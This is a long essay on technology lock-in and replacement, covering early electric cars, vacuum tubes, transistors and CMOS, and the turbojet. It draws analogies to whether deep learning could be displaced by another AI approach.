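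In *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, Kirsch puts more weight on how companies organised the business. The Electric Vehicle Company planned to run 12,000 electric taxis in large American cities, selling rides rather than cars. It built about 2,000, with batteries that weighed a ton and had to be changed after every trip, and it went into default in 1907. Kirsch told Rhodes that people blamed the technology, perhaps unfairly, and that the failure affected the industry for years. According to *Distant dream*, Down To Earth's review of the book, Kirsch thinks urban electric services might have survived if the industry had organised itself to support them by 1900 instead of 1910.

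Expectations of a better battery may also have hurt electric cars. In 1901 Thomas Edison announced that he was close to a much better battery, but it didn't properly reach the market until 1909, and it was not a dramatic improvement. Kirsch believes that many people who would have bought an electric car waited for the battery, or bought a petrol car in the meantime.

The business explanation does not fit Europe well. An electric taxi company opened in London in 1898 and closed the following year. Electric cars did worse in Britain and France than in the United States, and the American company's mistakes can hardly have been the reason. Kirsch's argument works best as an explanation of why electric cars lost out to petrol cars in cities, where they had a real chance.

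### What an earlier electricity grid might have changed

The most systematic evidence comes from Taalbi and Nielsen's *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (2021). They matched more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942 to data on local markets, roads, petrol supplies and electricity generation, and estimated how these conditions affected a manufacturer's choice of technology.

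Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast, as Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) reports. Electrics also did best in cities with many paved roads. They cost more on average, but mostly because they were luxury models, and the difference nearly disappeared when Taalbi and Nielsen compared cars of similar quality. Petrol and electric cars even had similar ranges, by their figures. In their own summary, Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they give an average of about 90 miles for electrics in the 1910s. (A similar range is not the same as similar convenience, because a driver could refill a petrol tank in minutes.)

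They then used the model to simulate a history in which the America of 1902 already had the electricity supply of 1917 or 1922. In both versions the balance tipped towards electric cars, especially in large cities. According to Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, electric cars might have reached 68–79% of the market with the 20-year head start. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely result would have been a divided system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars stronger in the countryside and for touring.

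The simulation's percentages are less certain than they look. They come from applying relationships that held when electricity was scarce to a country where it was plentiful. Places that got electricity early were also richer and more urban, and statistical controls may not remove all of that difference. The database lists car models, so it is better evidence of what carmakers chose to build than of what drivers would have bought.

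Foreman-Peck, writing 25 years earlier, thought that chance had little to do with the outcome, because four countries with different fuel prices, laws and roads all ended up with petrol. If steam had had an even chance in each country, the probability of it losing in all four would have been 1 in 16. The NESS's *Lack of Infrastructure Killed Early Electric Car* (2021) replies that the countries were not independent experiments, because the industry was international. Some of Foreman-Peck's evidence supports this reply. In 1905, for example, Henry Ford was studying a part from a crashed French car to find out why its steel was so strong and light.

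Foreman-Peck makes a better argument from the Locomobile, a steam car that outsold any petrol car of its day. If a small early lead were enough to lock in a technology, Americans would have kept driving steam cars.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Arthur's model, the tastes of a few early buyers can settle a market. Taalbi and Nielsen's result depends on a much larger change, moving the whole American grid forward by 15 or 20 years, so it doesn't show that petrol won by luck. It suggests that petrol cars were the better choice for most American drivers given the roads and power supply of 1902, and that electric cars could have been the better choice in cities given those of 1922. The evidence that circumstances locked in petrol is fairly good for cities but weak for long journeys, where petrol stays ahead even in the simulation.

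The next period looks more like lock-in in the strict sense, because carmakers didn't return to electricity even after the grid expanded. By then they had stopped developing the car battery, as Taalbi explains in RNZ's *How the electric car almost became the norm* (2025), while petrol engines improved every year. Working with Edison in the 1910s, Ford spent $1.5 million on a cheap electric car but gave up after a disagreement about batteries. Electric vehicles survived where range hardly mattered, such as on golf courses and in warehouses. Britain took up electric milk floats in the 1930s, when a national grid made electricity cheaper.

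### How electric cars came back

Regulation came first but achieved little by itself. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles, and the industry fought the rule. *Materials research, super batteries, and the technopolitics of electric automobility* (Eisler, 2017) notes Kirsch's theory that one of the carmakers' tactics was to invoke an imaginary "super battery", much as Edison's promises had once kept buyers waiting. General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, in 1996, but later ended the programme and scrapped the cars. The battery that General Motors and Toyota wanted had come from a company that developed it for consumer electronics, according to *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021).

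Sony started selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras. They stored several times as much energy per kilogram as lead–acid batteries, and demand for laptops and phones funded years of improvement. But in the 2000s, as Dugoua and Dumas describe, the car industry's favourite replacement for petrol was the fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen. Governments had supported research on both batteries and fuel cells since the early 1990s, but nobody wanted to build factories and refuelling networks for one if the rest of the world might choose the other.

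The stalemate between batteries and fuel cells ended because phones and laptops had given batteries a supply chain and know-how that fuel cells lacked. Around 2008, patents on car batteries surged while those on fuel cells declined, and from about 2010 the main governments began to support batteries together. Tesla, a new firm with no engine factories to protect, built the battery packs of its first car from thousands of small laptop-type cells.

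Battery prices then fell quickly. In surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF, the average lithium-ion battery pack cost more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, $137 in 2020 and $115 in 2024. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery for a mid-sized car cost over $66,000 in 2010 and about $6,900 in 2024.

China did more than any other country to turn cheap batteries into cheap cars. It began subsidising electric cars in 2009, and for several years it subsidised only those with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that China made nearly 75% of the world's electric cars in 2025 and over 80% of its battery cells. In China, 70% of the battery-only cars sold that year were cheaper than the average conventional car.

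Electric cars made up 25% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. The share was nearly 55% in China, 28% in Europe and just under 10% in the United States. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) forecasts a worldwide share of 29% for 2026. Sales of cars with only a combustion engine peaked in 2017.

These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. Battery-only cars were 65% of electric sales in 2025, or about 16% of all new cars. The IEA estimates that about 5% of cars in use are electric, far below the electric share of sales.

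Policy still strongly influences sales. After the United States ended its tax credits in September 2025, electric car sales in the last quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier. Some buyers had rushed to buy before the deadline, which exaggerates the fall. But sales in New Zealand also fell, by 70% in 2024, after its government withdrew a discount.

### A forecast from 1996

In 1996, when electric cars had almost none of the market, Cowan and Hulten's *Escaping Lock-in* listed six things that might free the car industry from petrol. The table compares each with what happened, and its verdicts are matters of judgment.

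| Way out | What happened | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis in the existing technology | Concern about emissions and oil prices grew, but petrol cars kept working and improving | Somewhat |
| Regulation | California, the EU and China all pushed carmakers towards electric cars | Yes |
| A technological breakthrough | Lithium-ion batteries became good and cheap enough | Yes, decisively |
| A change in taste | Some buyers came to prefer electric cars, though it is hard to separate this from price and performance | Somewhat |
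| Niche markets | Phones and laptops paid for better batteries, and expensive electric cars followed | Yes |
| New scientific results | The main discoveries behind lithium-ion batteries were made before 1996, but climate science strengthened the case for regulation | Indirectly |

A list this broad could hardly have scored badly, because almost any revival of the electric car would have involved a breakthrough, a regulation or a niche. The list also gave no dates and didn't rank its six items.

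Cowan and Hulten's other predictions were riskier. They were rightly pessimistic about a rapid transition, since electric cars took almost 30 years to reach a quarter of sales. They thought regulation could create enough niches for growth to become self-sustaining, which describes California and China quite well. They also suggested that the electric car might become "a visible part of the automobile market", which was correct for the 2010s but much too cautious for China in 2025.

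Their paper stressed that other industries help to keep a technology locked in, as the oil industry did for petrol cars. The way out of that lock-in also came from another industry, which made batteries for cameras and laptops. The paper's six headings are broad enough to cover this, but they gave a reader in 1996 no particular reason to watch those batteries.

Forecasters did no better when the change was much closer. In an interview that Rhodes quoted in 2014, Bill Reinert, who had managed Toyota's advanced technology group, predicted that the market for electric cars would stay small. Cars with the new batteries had been on sale for several years by then. Reinert assumed that the case for electric cars rested on cutting carbon emissions, which would require cleaning up the whole electricity grid, but many later buyers chose them because they were cheap to run.

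### What could play the battery's part in AI?

Deep learning has already made a comeback somewhat like the electric car's. Video game chips helped revive it, as better batteries helped revive electric cars. A neglected approach to AI can therefore win, and the technology it lacks can come from outside the field.

To find the next such case, one could ask what single obstacle holds back a neglected approach, and whether people are already reducing that obstacle for other reasons. For symbolic AI, the obstacle was often the labour of writing down facts and rules by hand. Language models can now write code and formal statements very cheaply, so deep learning might do for symbolic AI what better batteries did for electric cars. For example, a language model might write a large program of explicit rules that then did most of the intellectual work without the model.

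Brain-inspired networks, whose units stay idle until a signal arrives, lack suitable chips. Makers of watches, hearing aids and battery-powered sensors have their own reasons to want chips that use almost no power when idle. If they produced such chips in large numbers, AI researchers could try these networks at a scale that nobody can afford today. Researchers would still need a good way to train the networks.

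Both examples are speculative, and most losing technologies don't return. Steam cars lost to petrol as electric cars did, and never came back. Fuel cells failed to replace petrol despite years of public funding and attention from the world's carmakers. An approach may have several problems, and one cheap component won't fix them all. Fuel cells also show that experts can pick the wrong successor, since the industry favoured them in the 2000s but battery cars succeeded instead.

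The analogy is also weak because of regulation. Governments supported electric cars because petrol cars cause pollution that their drivers don't pay for. No comparable policy favours replacing deep learning with another method. One could arise, for example if regulators required systems whose reasoning people can check, but without such a policy a successor would have to be more capable or cheaper.

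The most obvious difference between petrol cars and deep learning is in their physical equipment. Petrol had filling stations everywhere, and a new petrol car can stay on the road for around 20 years. AI companies replace their chips much faster than that, so a successor to deep learning that ran on new chips could spread more quickly than electric cars have.

But slow turnover explains only a small part of petrol's long dominance. Drivers replaced the world's cars several times over between 1910 and 2010, and they kept buying petrol ones because no battery was good enough. After suitable batteries arrived, electric cars took about 15 years to reach a quarter of sales. In AI, the fast replacement of chips would shorten the switch to a viable alternative, perhaps to a few years, but it would do little to shorten the wait for one. That wait depends on when somebody finds what the alternative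 lacks, as electric cars lacked a good battery.

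## Vacuum tubes, transistors and silicon CMOS

Transistors replaced vacuum tubes quickly and have dominated electronics ever since. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, made the first transistor in December 1947, and by 1960 engineers were designing new computers without vacuum tubes. CMOS, one way of arranging transistors, has outlasted several technologies that experts expected to replace it.

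### What tubes did, and why Bell Labs wanted something else

A vacuum tube is an airless glass bulb in which an electric current heats a metal part until it gives off electrons. The electrons pass through a wire grid to a positively charged plate. A small change in the grid's voltage causes a large change in the flow of electrons, so the tube can strengthen a weak signal, such as a voice on a long telephone line, or act as a switch. Computers need many switches, and ENIAC, an American computer of 1945, had about 18,000 tubes.

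A transistor does the same jobs inside a solid piece of semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon whose conductivity engineers can control. A small current or voltage at one contact controls a larger current between two others. Unlike a tube, a transistor has no filament that must be heated and can burn out.

Bell Labs first tried to improve the vacuum tube. Mervin Kelly, a tube expert who became research director in 1936, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on better tubes, with little success, before taking solid-state physics seriously, according to PBS's *Mervin Kelly*. After World War II, he backed a new group that looked for semiconductor replacements for the telephone system's unreliable tubes and mechanical switches, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*.

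### From hearing aids to computers

The first transistors were worse than tubes for most buyers. They were noisy and could handle little power. They cost about $20 each, compared with $1 for a tube, according to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999). TRADIC, a computer that Bell Labs built for the military in 1954 with almost 800 transistors, was slightly slower than the tube computers of its day. But it ran on less than 100 watts, while ENIAC had needed about 150,000.

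Transistors sold first to people who cared more about size and power than about price. The online *History of Computer Communications* estimates that manufacturers had made about 90,000 of the earliest type by 1952, mostly for the military. Late that year, Sonotone began selling a hearing aid with one transistor and two tubes for $229.50. AT&T gave hearing-aid makers free licences, and within months a competitor was charging $74.50, according to PBS's *Hearing Aid*. By 1954, 97% of hearing aids used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. The Regency TR-1, a pocket radio, went on sale that October at $49.95 and sold more than 100,000.

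These were still small markets. American firms sold just over 3 million transistors in 1955, while makers of new radios, televisions and similar equipment used about 250 million tubes a year, according to Radio & Television News (1956). Computers switched to transistors next, during the 1950s, and by 1960 new designs used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. IBM replaced its tube-based 709 with a transistor version after one year.

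Silicon was also replacing germanium in transistors. It cost more but worked over a wider range of temperatures, so the American military was willing to pay for it. The figures below are for American sales and come from *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999).

| Year | Germanium transistors (millions) | Average price | Silicon transistors (millions) | Average price |
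|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27.7 | $1.85 | 1.0 | $17.81 |
| 1960 | 119.1 | $1.70 | 8.8 | $11.27 |
| 1963 | 249.4 | $0.69 | 50.6 | $2.65 |
| 1965 | 333.6 | $0.50 | 274.5 | $0.86 |

Silicon's price fell by 95% in eight years, largely because engineers at the Californian firm Fairchild invented the planar process, which makes many transistors at once on a flat slice of silicon. Germanium didn't suit the process. Philips and Siemens, which were good at making germanium transistors and served mostly consumer markets, were reluctant to switch to silicon and fell behind.

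Tubes lasted longest in products where they were cheap and their heat was acceptable. Televisions accounted for only $0.3 million of the roughly $250 million worth of transistors sold in the United States in 1963. A report by the US International Trade Commission still includes figures for receiving tubes, the type used in radios and televisions, for the first half of 1974. Most microwave ovens still contain a magnetron, which is a vacuum tube.

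### What happened to the tube makers

In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the consultant Richard Foster argues that established firms usually lose when one technology replaces another, and he uses the tube makers as an example. The American tube makers did lose, but they hadn't ignored the transistor. Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce a list of the ten leading transistor makers of 1955, five of which also made tubes: Philco, Sylvania, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse. The list omits Raytheon, another tube maker, which the Computer History Museum considers the largest transistor maker of 1952–55. Raytheon decided to leave the business in 1962, according to Burgess (2009). By 1975 RCA was the only American tube maker among the top ten producers of integrated circuits.

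The tube makers also did a lot of semiconductor research. The economist John Tilton found that in 1959, eight tube makers and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, received 78% of the government's research money for semiconductors and did half of the research that companies funded themselves, but made only 37% of sales.

Langlois and Steinmueller favour an explanation based on managers' attention. Semiconductors were a small part of a huge company at General Electric or RCA, but they dominated corporate strategy at Texas Instruments and Fairchild. AT&T also made entry easy by licensing the transistor widely, and engineers kept leaving to start new firms. *Business*, a late-1950s report in Time, describes an engineer who founded General Transistor in 1954 with $105,000, ignoring advice that only giant firms could hold a market.

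Japan's experience supports part of this explanation. Its tube makers had smaller tube businesses to protect and moved readily into transistors. Several of them led the world in memory chips in the 1980s. A company could evidently survive the change if it had enough reason to commit to the new technology.

Klepper's work suggested that today's AI leaders might develop deep learning's successor themselves, but the tube makers show that heavy spending on research doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Texas Instruments more than General Electric in that AI is their whole business, so their managers are unlikely to overlook a better method. But like the tube makers, they face pressure from new competitors, because AI researchers publish many of their methods and often leave to start rival companies, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

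### How CMOS took over

Most early chips used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. In a metal–oxide–semiconductor (MOS) transistor, the control contact, called the gate, lies on a thin layer of insulator above the silicon. The gate's voltage opens or closes a channel for current underneath. Frank Wanlass made MOS transistors at Fairchild in 1962. Riezenman, writing about Wanlass's work, calls them a great disappointment because the voltage needed to switch them on was high and unstable.

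An n-channel MOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-channel MOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low. In 1963 Wanlass and a colleague, C. T. Sah, showed the advantage of pairing the two, an arrangement now called complementary MOS, or CMOS. In the simplest CMOS circuit, one input controls both gates. A high input turns on the n-channel transistor, which connects the output to ground, and a low input turns on the p-channel transistor, which connects the output to the power supply. When the input is steady, one of the two transistors is off, so almost no current flows from the supply to ground.

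The main alternatives wasted power. NMOS circuits, which used only n-channel transistors, drew current whenever their output was low, and the fastest bipolar circuits drew it all the time. A CMOS circuit uses energy mainly when it switches:

power ≈ share of circuits switching × total capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Capacitance here measures how much charge the circuits must move to change their voltage. Suppose a chip has 100,000 simple circuits and runs at 5 volts. In NMOS, if half of them draw 0.1 milliamps at any moment, the chip uses 25 watts. In CMOS, if each circuit has a capacitance of 0.1 picofarads and one in ten switches during each clock cycle, at 10 million cycles a second, the chip uses 0.25 watts. These illustrative numbers show why the difference in power use became decisive as chips grew.

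CMOS was slow at first, so it sold in products that didn't need speed. According to the Computer History Museum's *1963*, RCA developed it for aerospace, and the first large markets were digital watches and portable instruments. By 1978 engineers at Hitachi had made a CMOS memory chip fast enough to compete with the alternatives. Designers were soon putting hundreds of thousands of transistors on a chip, and heat became a major problem. CMOS replaced NMOS in most new processors during the 1980s. Large computers switched later. IBM's first CMOS mainframes, in 1994, were slower than its bipolar ones, and CMOS took about four more years to overtake them.

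### The rivals that failed

Gallium arsenide did not replace silicon in computers, though it seemed a natural successor because electrons move through it several times more easily. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, used it for the Cray-3, but his company placed only one of these machines with a customer before going bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide is brittle and expensive, and it doesn't form a good insulating oxide as silicon does. It also makes poor p-channel transistors, so engineers couldn't easily use it for low-power CMOS circuits. It found lasting uses in lasers and in the radio circuits of mobile phones.

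IBM spent more than a decade on superconducting switches, which are extremely fast and use very little power but work only a few degrees above absolute zero. It ended the main project in 1983, after the memory chips had run into trouble and silicon had improved so much that the expected advantage no longer seemed worth the effort.

Silicon also outlasted many predictions of its end, including repeated predictions that engineers would soon be unable to print finer patterns on chips. One of the most serious concerned the insulator under the gate, which engineers made thinner with each generation. In 1999 David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs found that silicon dioxide stops insulating properly below about 0.7 nanometres, a thickness of only a few atoms. A commentary in the same issue of *Nature* was titled "The end of the road for silicon?"

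The limit was real for silicon dioxide but did not apply to CMOS in general. In 2007 Intel began using a hafnium-based insulator. Hafnium oxide has about five times the dielectric constant (k) of silicon dioxide, so a layer five times as thick gives the gate about the same control over the channel and lets much less current leak through.

Leakage also increased as the channel became shorter, because a gate on top of it could no longer shut it off completely. Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley had published a solution in 1999, funded by an American defence agency looking for ways past the expected limits. In their FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it. Intel introduced its version in 2011. In *On the Basis of Brain*, the innovation economists Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) expected such three-dimensional transistors to keep density and speed rising until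 about 2025. In the FinFET's successor, the gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Samsung began making these in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025.

In 2026 CMOS is still the basis of nearly all processors and memory chips, including those that run AI. The trade publication EEJournal calls it the foundation of almost every integrated circuit now made. But it no longer improves in every way at once. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% halved its area, made it about 40% faster and let it run at a lower voltage. Then voltages almost stopped falling, because a transistor that turns on at a very low voltage never turns off completely. Clock speeds levelled off too, and designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel.

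### New processors built from the same transistors

Prytkova and Vannuccini describe how AI strained the established processor design, which they trace to the mathematician John von Neumann. A central processing unit (CPU) fetches an instruction and some data from memory, calculates and stores the result, then moves on to the next instruction. This lets it run almost any program, but it spends much of its time and energy moving data. A neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time, so a CPU is poorly suited to it.

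A GPU has thousands of simpler processing cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Prytkova and Vannuccini cite a 2009 study in which GPUs trained neural networks 12 to 72 times faster than CPUs did. A GPU still technically follows von Neumann's design, because each core depends on memory as a CPU does. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, departs further from that design. Its arithmetic units are arranged in a grid and pass numbers directly to one another, without accessing memory after each step. This saves time and energy, but it suits only very regular calculations.

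Prytkova and Vannuccini argue that buyers weigh speed and energy use against flexibility, meaning how much software a chip can run. In their model, a chip's value is its efficiency multiplied by the share of all software it runs. In a made-up example, an established chip runs 93% of software and a new one 14.5%, so the new chip has to be 6.4 times as efficient to be worth as much. If the new chip's share rises to 28% and the old one's falls to 86%, the new chip has to be only 3.1 times as efficient.

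They thought chipmakers might combine several kinds of processor on one "platform" chip that serves most customers, or the market might split between specialised chips. They suggested that data centres would favour specialised chips and that phones and laptops would favour combined ones, which is roughly what happened. Nvidia's GPUs compete with Google's and Amazon's own AI chips in data centres, while Apple's laptop chips combine a CPU, a GPU and a neural-network processor. Their patent evidence is weaker, because the patent class they used for the new designs covers neural networks in general. They found nearly twice as many patent families for the new designs as for the old ones in 2014–16, but that count probably includes many inventions that aren't chips.

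CPUs, GPUs and TPUs are all made of CMOS transistors. AI changed which processors companies buy but not the type of transistor in them, because CMOS transistors can be wired into almost any processor. Gradient descent is similarly general, which is why it outlasted the changes of architecture described earlier.

### Is deep learning more like the tube or CMOS?

The transistor, which replaced the vacuum tube, works on a different physical principle. CMOS uses pairs of transistors in which each gate's voltage controls a channel in silicon, and it has lasted because engineers could change its materials and shape while keeping that principle. Deep learning's recent history looks more like that of CMOS, because it has kept layered networks and gradient descent while the parts around them changed.

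But engineers also kept improving tubes for about forty years. They created a better vacuum, added grids, and shrank some tubes enough to fit inside artillery shells. In 1945 someone could have argued, with good evidence, that tubes had been adapted to every demand so far. A record of steady improvement therefore can't show whether deep learning resembles tubes or silicon CMOS.

A better guide to how long a technology will last is whether its worst faults come from its basic principle. Most tubes had to heat a piece of metal, so they used a lot of power and eventually burned out, and Kelly's spending couldn't change that. The leaky insulator in CMOS could be replaced without changing the basic principle of the transistor.

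One of deep learning's main faults is that it needs so much data. A person hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while the smallest Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The cause may be gradient descent, which trains a model through many small adjustments. It could also be the architecture or the kind of data, both of which developers can change. Models can already learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, though this learning isn't stored in their weights.

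The number of examples it takes to teach a model a lasting new skill should help show which precedent fits deep learning. If that number falls steeply while developers keep using gradient descent, the fault can be fixed within deep learning, as the leaky insulator was fixed within CMOS. If it hardly changes after years of well-funded effort, deep learning starts to look more like the vacuum tube, whose faults were overcome by replacing it with the transistor.

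Sales of rival technologies help show whether anything better exists. Both the transistor and gallium arsenide won markets where their strengths mattered. The transistor then became much cheaper and spread from hearing aids to radios and computers, while gallium arsenide mostly stayed in its original markets. A rival to deep learning would be a serious threat if it kept spreading to new kinds of work as its costs fell.

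At the end of 2026, no method outside deep learning is spreading among general-purpose AI systems the way the transistor spread through electronics, so for now deep learning resembles CMOS more than the vacuum tube. That is reassuring only in the short run, because a replacement can spread within a decade. Transistor hearing aids went on sale in 1952, and by 1960 new computer designs no longer used tubes.

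## Presumptive anomaly and the turbojet

The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the inventors of the jet engine were responding to a failure that hadn't happened yet, which he called a presumptive anomaly. Bell Labs looked for a solid-state switch because vacuum tubes were already burning out and wasting power, but the jet's inventors had no comparable complaint about piston engines. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* notes that the power of aircraft piston engines rose tenfold between 1925 and 1945, from under 350 to over 3,500 horsepower.

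In Kuhn's account of science, an anomaly is a result that the accepted theory can't explain. Nineteenth-century astronomers, for instance, found that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The theory had already failed to match an observation, and other astronomers could check that observation.

A presumptive anomaly arises before the existing technology has failed, when scientific knowledge implies either that it will fail or work badly under some future condition, or that a radically different technology would do a much better job. This evidence is a prediction, so it can be wrong. It can also appear while the old technology is still improving quickly, and trends in measured performance may give no warning.

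### Why propellers run out of speed

A propeller blade is a small rotating wing, and its tip moves around and forward at the same time. Take a propeller 3 metres across that turns at 1,500 revolutions a minute, or 25 a second, on an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second (about 450 mph). Each tip travels π × 3 × 25 ≈ 236 metres a second around the circle. The two motions are at right angles, so the tip's speed through the air is:

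√(236² + 200²) ≈ 309 metres a second

Sound travels at 340 metres a second at sea level, and its speed is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. At 9 kilometres the standard temperature is about 230 kelvin, compared with 288 at sea level, so sound travels at about 304 metres a second. The propeller tips are therefore moving slightly faster than sound, although the aircraft is flying much slower than sound.

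According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow*, when a wing nears the speed of sound, the air ahead doesn't start to move aside before the wing arrives, so pressure builds up into shock waves. These turn useful energy into heat and make the airflow break away from the wing's surface, and drag rises sharply. On a propeller, more of the engine's power then goes into overcoming drag and less into thrust.

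Designers could delay the problem by turning the propeller more slowly. At 1,000 revolutions a minute the same tips would move at only 254 metres a second, though the propeller would need more or larger blades to absorb the same power. Designers could also exceed the limit. The Soviet Tu-95, a turbine-driven bomber of the 1950s, flew at over 250 metres a second with supersonic propeller tips, though it was famously loud.

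### What the inventors saw

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The turbine can also drive a propeller. A turbojet has no propeller, and the gas rushing out of the back pushes the aircraft forward.

Gas turbines looked hopeless for aircraft in 1920 because their compressors and turbines wasted too much energy. In 1926 Alan Griffith, a British government scientist, explained that this was partly because the blades had the wrong shape, so air broke away from them as it does from a stalled wing. He showed that blades designed as small wings could be far more efficient, but he wanted the turbine to drive a propeller.

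Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, began looking for an alternative to the piston engine and propeller in 1928. By the end of 1929, he had thought of using a turbine's exhaust for thrust. The Air Ministry consulted Griffith, who found a mistake in Whittle's calculations and thought his assumptions were too optimistic. The ministry declined to support the idea. Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930.

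The assumptions were ambitious. According to Meher-Homji, Whittle needed a compressor that raised air pressure fourfold when existing ones managed 2.5 times, and he had to raise compressor efficiency from 65% to 80%. Fuel also had to burn ten times as intensely as in the best boilers.

In Germany, the physicist Hans von Ohain worked on a similar engine from the mid-1930s with the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Heinkel's He 178 made the first jet flight on 27 August 1939, and Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941. Both countries had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944.

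Constant argues that new aerodynamic theory indicated both that streamlined aircraft could fly at speeds where propellers worked badly and that an efficient gas turbine was possible. The prediction about propellers would not have been enough without an alternative to them.

### Buckingham's calculation

Seven years before Whittle thought of the turbojet, a careful study had concluded that jets couldn't compete. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards, worked out the fuel consumption of a jet for the US Army's Air Service. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, published his study, *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (dated March 1922), as Report 159.

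In the design Buckingham analysed, a piston engine drove a piston compressor. The compressed air mixed with fuel, burned and left through a nozzle. Buckingham assumed air at sea-level pressure and 15 pounds of air for each pound of fuel, as in an ordinary petrol engine. He compared the jet with a propeller assumed to turn 70% of its engine's power into useful thrust at every flying speed. The propeller's engine burned about 0.7 pounds of fuel to deliver one horsepower of thrust for an hour. The jet's figures below are for air at 30°F, compressed to ten times its original pressure.

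| Flying speed (mph) | Jet's fuel per thrust horsepower-hour (pounds) | Compared with the propeller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2 | 10 times |
| 200 | 3.7 | 5 times |
| 250 | 3.0 | 4 times |
| 350 | 2.2 | 3 times |

Buckingham considered 250 mph the highest foreseeable speed. Even at that speed, the jet would burn four times as much fuel as an engine-driven propeller, and its machinery would be heavier and have about twice as many moving parts. He saw no prospect that "jet propulsion of the sort here considered" would ever be practical, even for military use.

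The physics was sound. An engine gets thrust from the momentum it gives to the air. That momentum rises in proportion to the air's speed, but the energy needed rises with the square of the speed. For the same thrust, pushing a lot of air slowly therefore takes less energy than pushing a little air fast. Buckingham's jet pushed out a small amount of gas at about a mile a second and wasted most of its energy.

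But Buckingham's conclusion applied only to the design and speeds he considered. A turbine can drive a much lighter compressor and handle far more air, so early turbojets took in several times as much air per pound of fuel and had cooler, slower exhaust. Attainable speeds also rose quickly, and by 1939 a piston-engined aircraft had reached 469 mph. Buckingham assumed a fixed propeller efficiency of 70%, which left out the loss of efficiency near the speed of sound that later made jets attractive.

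In the table, the jet's disadvantage shrinks steadily as speed rises, so a reader in 1922 could have asked what would happen at 500 mph. Most of the error came from generalizing a result about one jet engine to all jets.

Researchers could make the same mistake with alternatives to deep learning. A method that runs badly on GPUs, like the methods that lost the hardware lottery, might still do well on hardware designed for it.

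### Historians' objections to Constant

Von Ohain's recollections fit Constant's theory only partly. He remembered being struck by how noisy and rough propeller aircraft were, which is a complaint about the aircraft of the time rather than a prediction. Meher-Homji, however, writes that both inventors clearly saw that fast flight would require a replacement for the propeller.

In *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), Hermione Giffard objects to histories that focus on heroic inventors, and gives more credit to the established companies that made the engine work and produced it in quantity. Giffard also argues that Germany built many jets partly because they were cheaper to make than advanced piston engines and could burn poorer fuel. Wartime shortages may therefore explain why Germany adopted them better than aerodynamic theory does.

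An article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) criticises Giffard in turn for starting the story in 1936. It points out that Whittle's patent became public in April 1931, that the Berlin patent office registered it that August, and that details went to aircraft companies and research institutes. Air & Space Forces Association's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) says the two men invented the jet engine independently. If German engineers had read the patent, the two inventions would be weaker evidence that aerodynamic science was leading engineers everywhere towards the jet.

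Brian Arthur, an economist who studied lock-in, raises a different problem. *The structure of invention* groups Constant with writers who explain new technologies as variations on old ones, with the fittest variations surviving. Arthur argues that this explains gradual improvement well, but not how somebody thinks of an engine that works on a new principle.

The turbojet succeeded, but IBM's superconducting switches failed, even though they also met Constant's definition and their promise rested on sound physics. A presumptive anomaly justifies looking for a successor but gives little reason to expect one by a particular date.

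### Testing four arguments about deep learning

Several researchers have argued that deep learning, or today's version of it, must run into a limit. Their arguments resemble the case for the turbojet if they have a scientific premise, a future condition under which the limit matters, and a rival principle that avoids the limit. The table shows which of these three elements are present in four well-known arguments, though the entries are matters of judgment.

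| Argument | Scientific premise | When it matters | Rival that escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text will run out | Good: measured scaling laws | When training uses most public text | Learning from practice tasks, still deep learning |
| Errors compound | Weak: assumes that models can't correct errors | Very long answers | Planning with a learned model of the world, still deep learning |
| Networks can't keep learning | Good: experiments | Jobs that require learning for months | Modified gradient training, mostly still deep learning |
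| Attention costs too much | Good, but the proof rests on an unproved assumption | Very long inputs | Recurrent layers, still deep learning |

All four arguments are weakest in the last column. Whittle could describe an engine with no propeller, but none of them includes a working alternative to layered networks and gradient descent.

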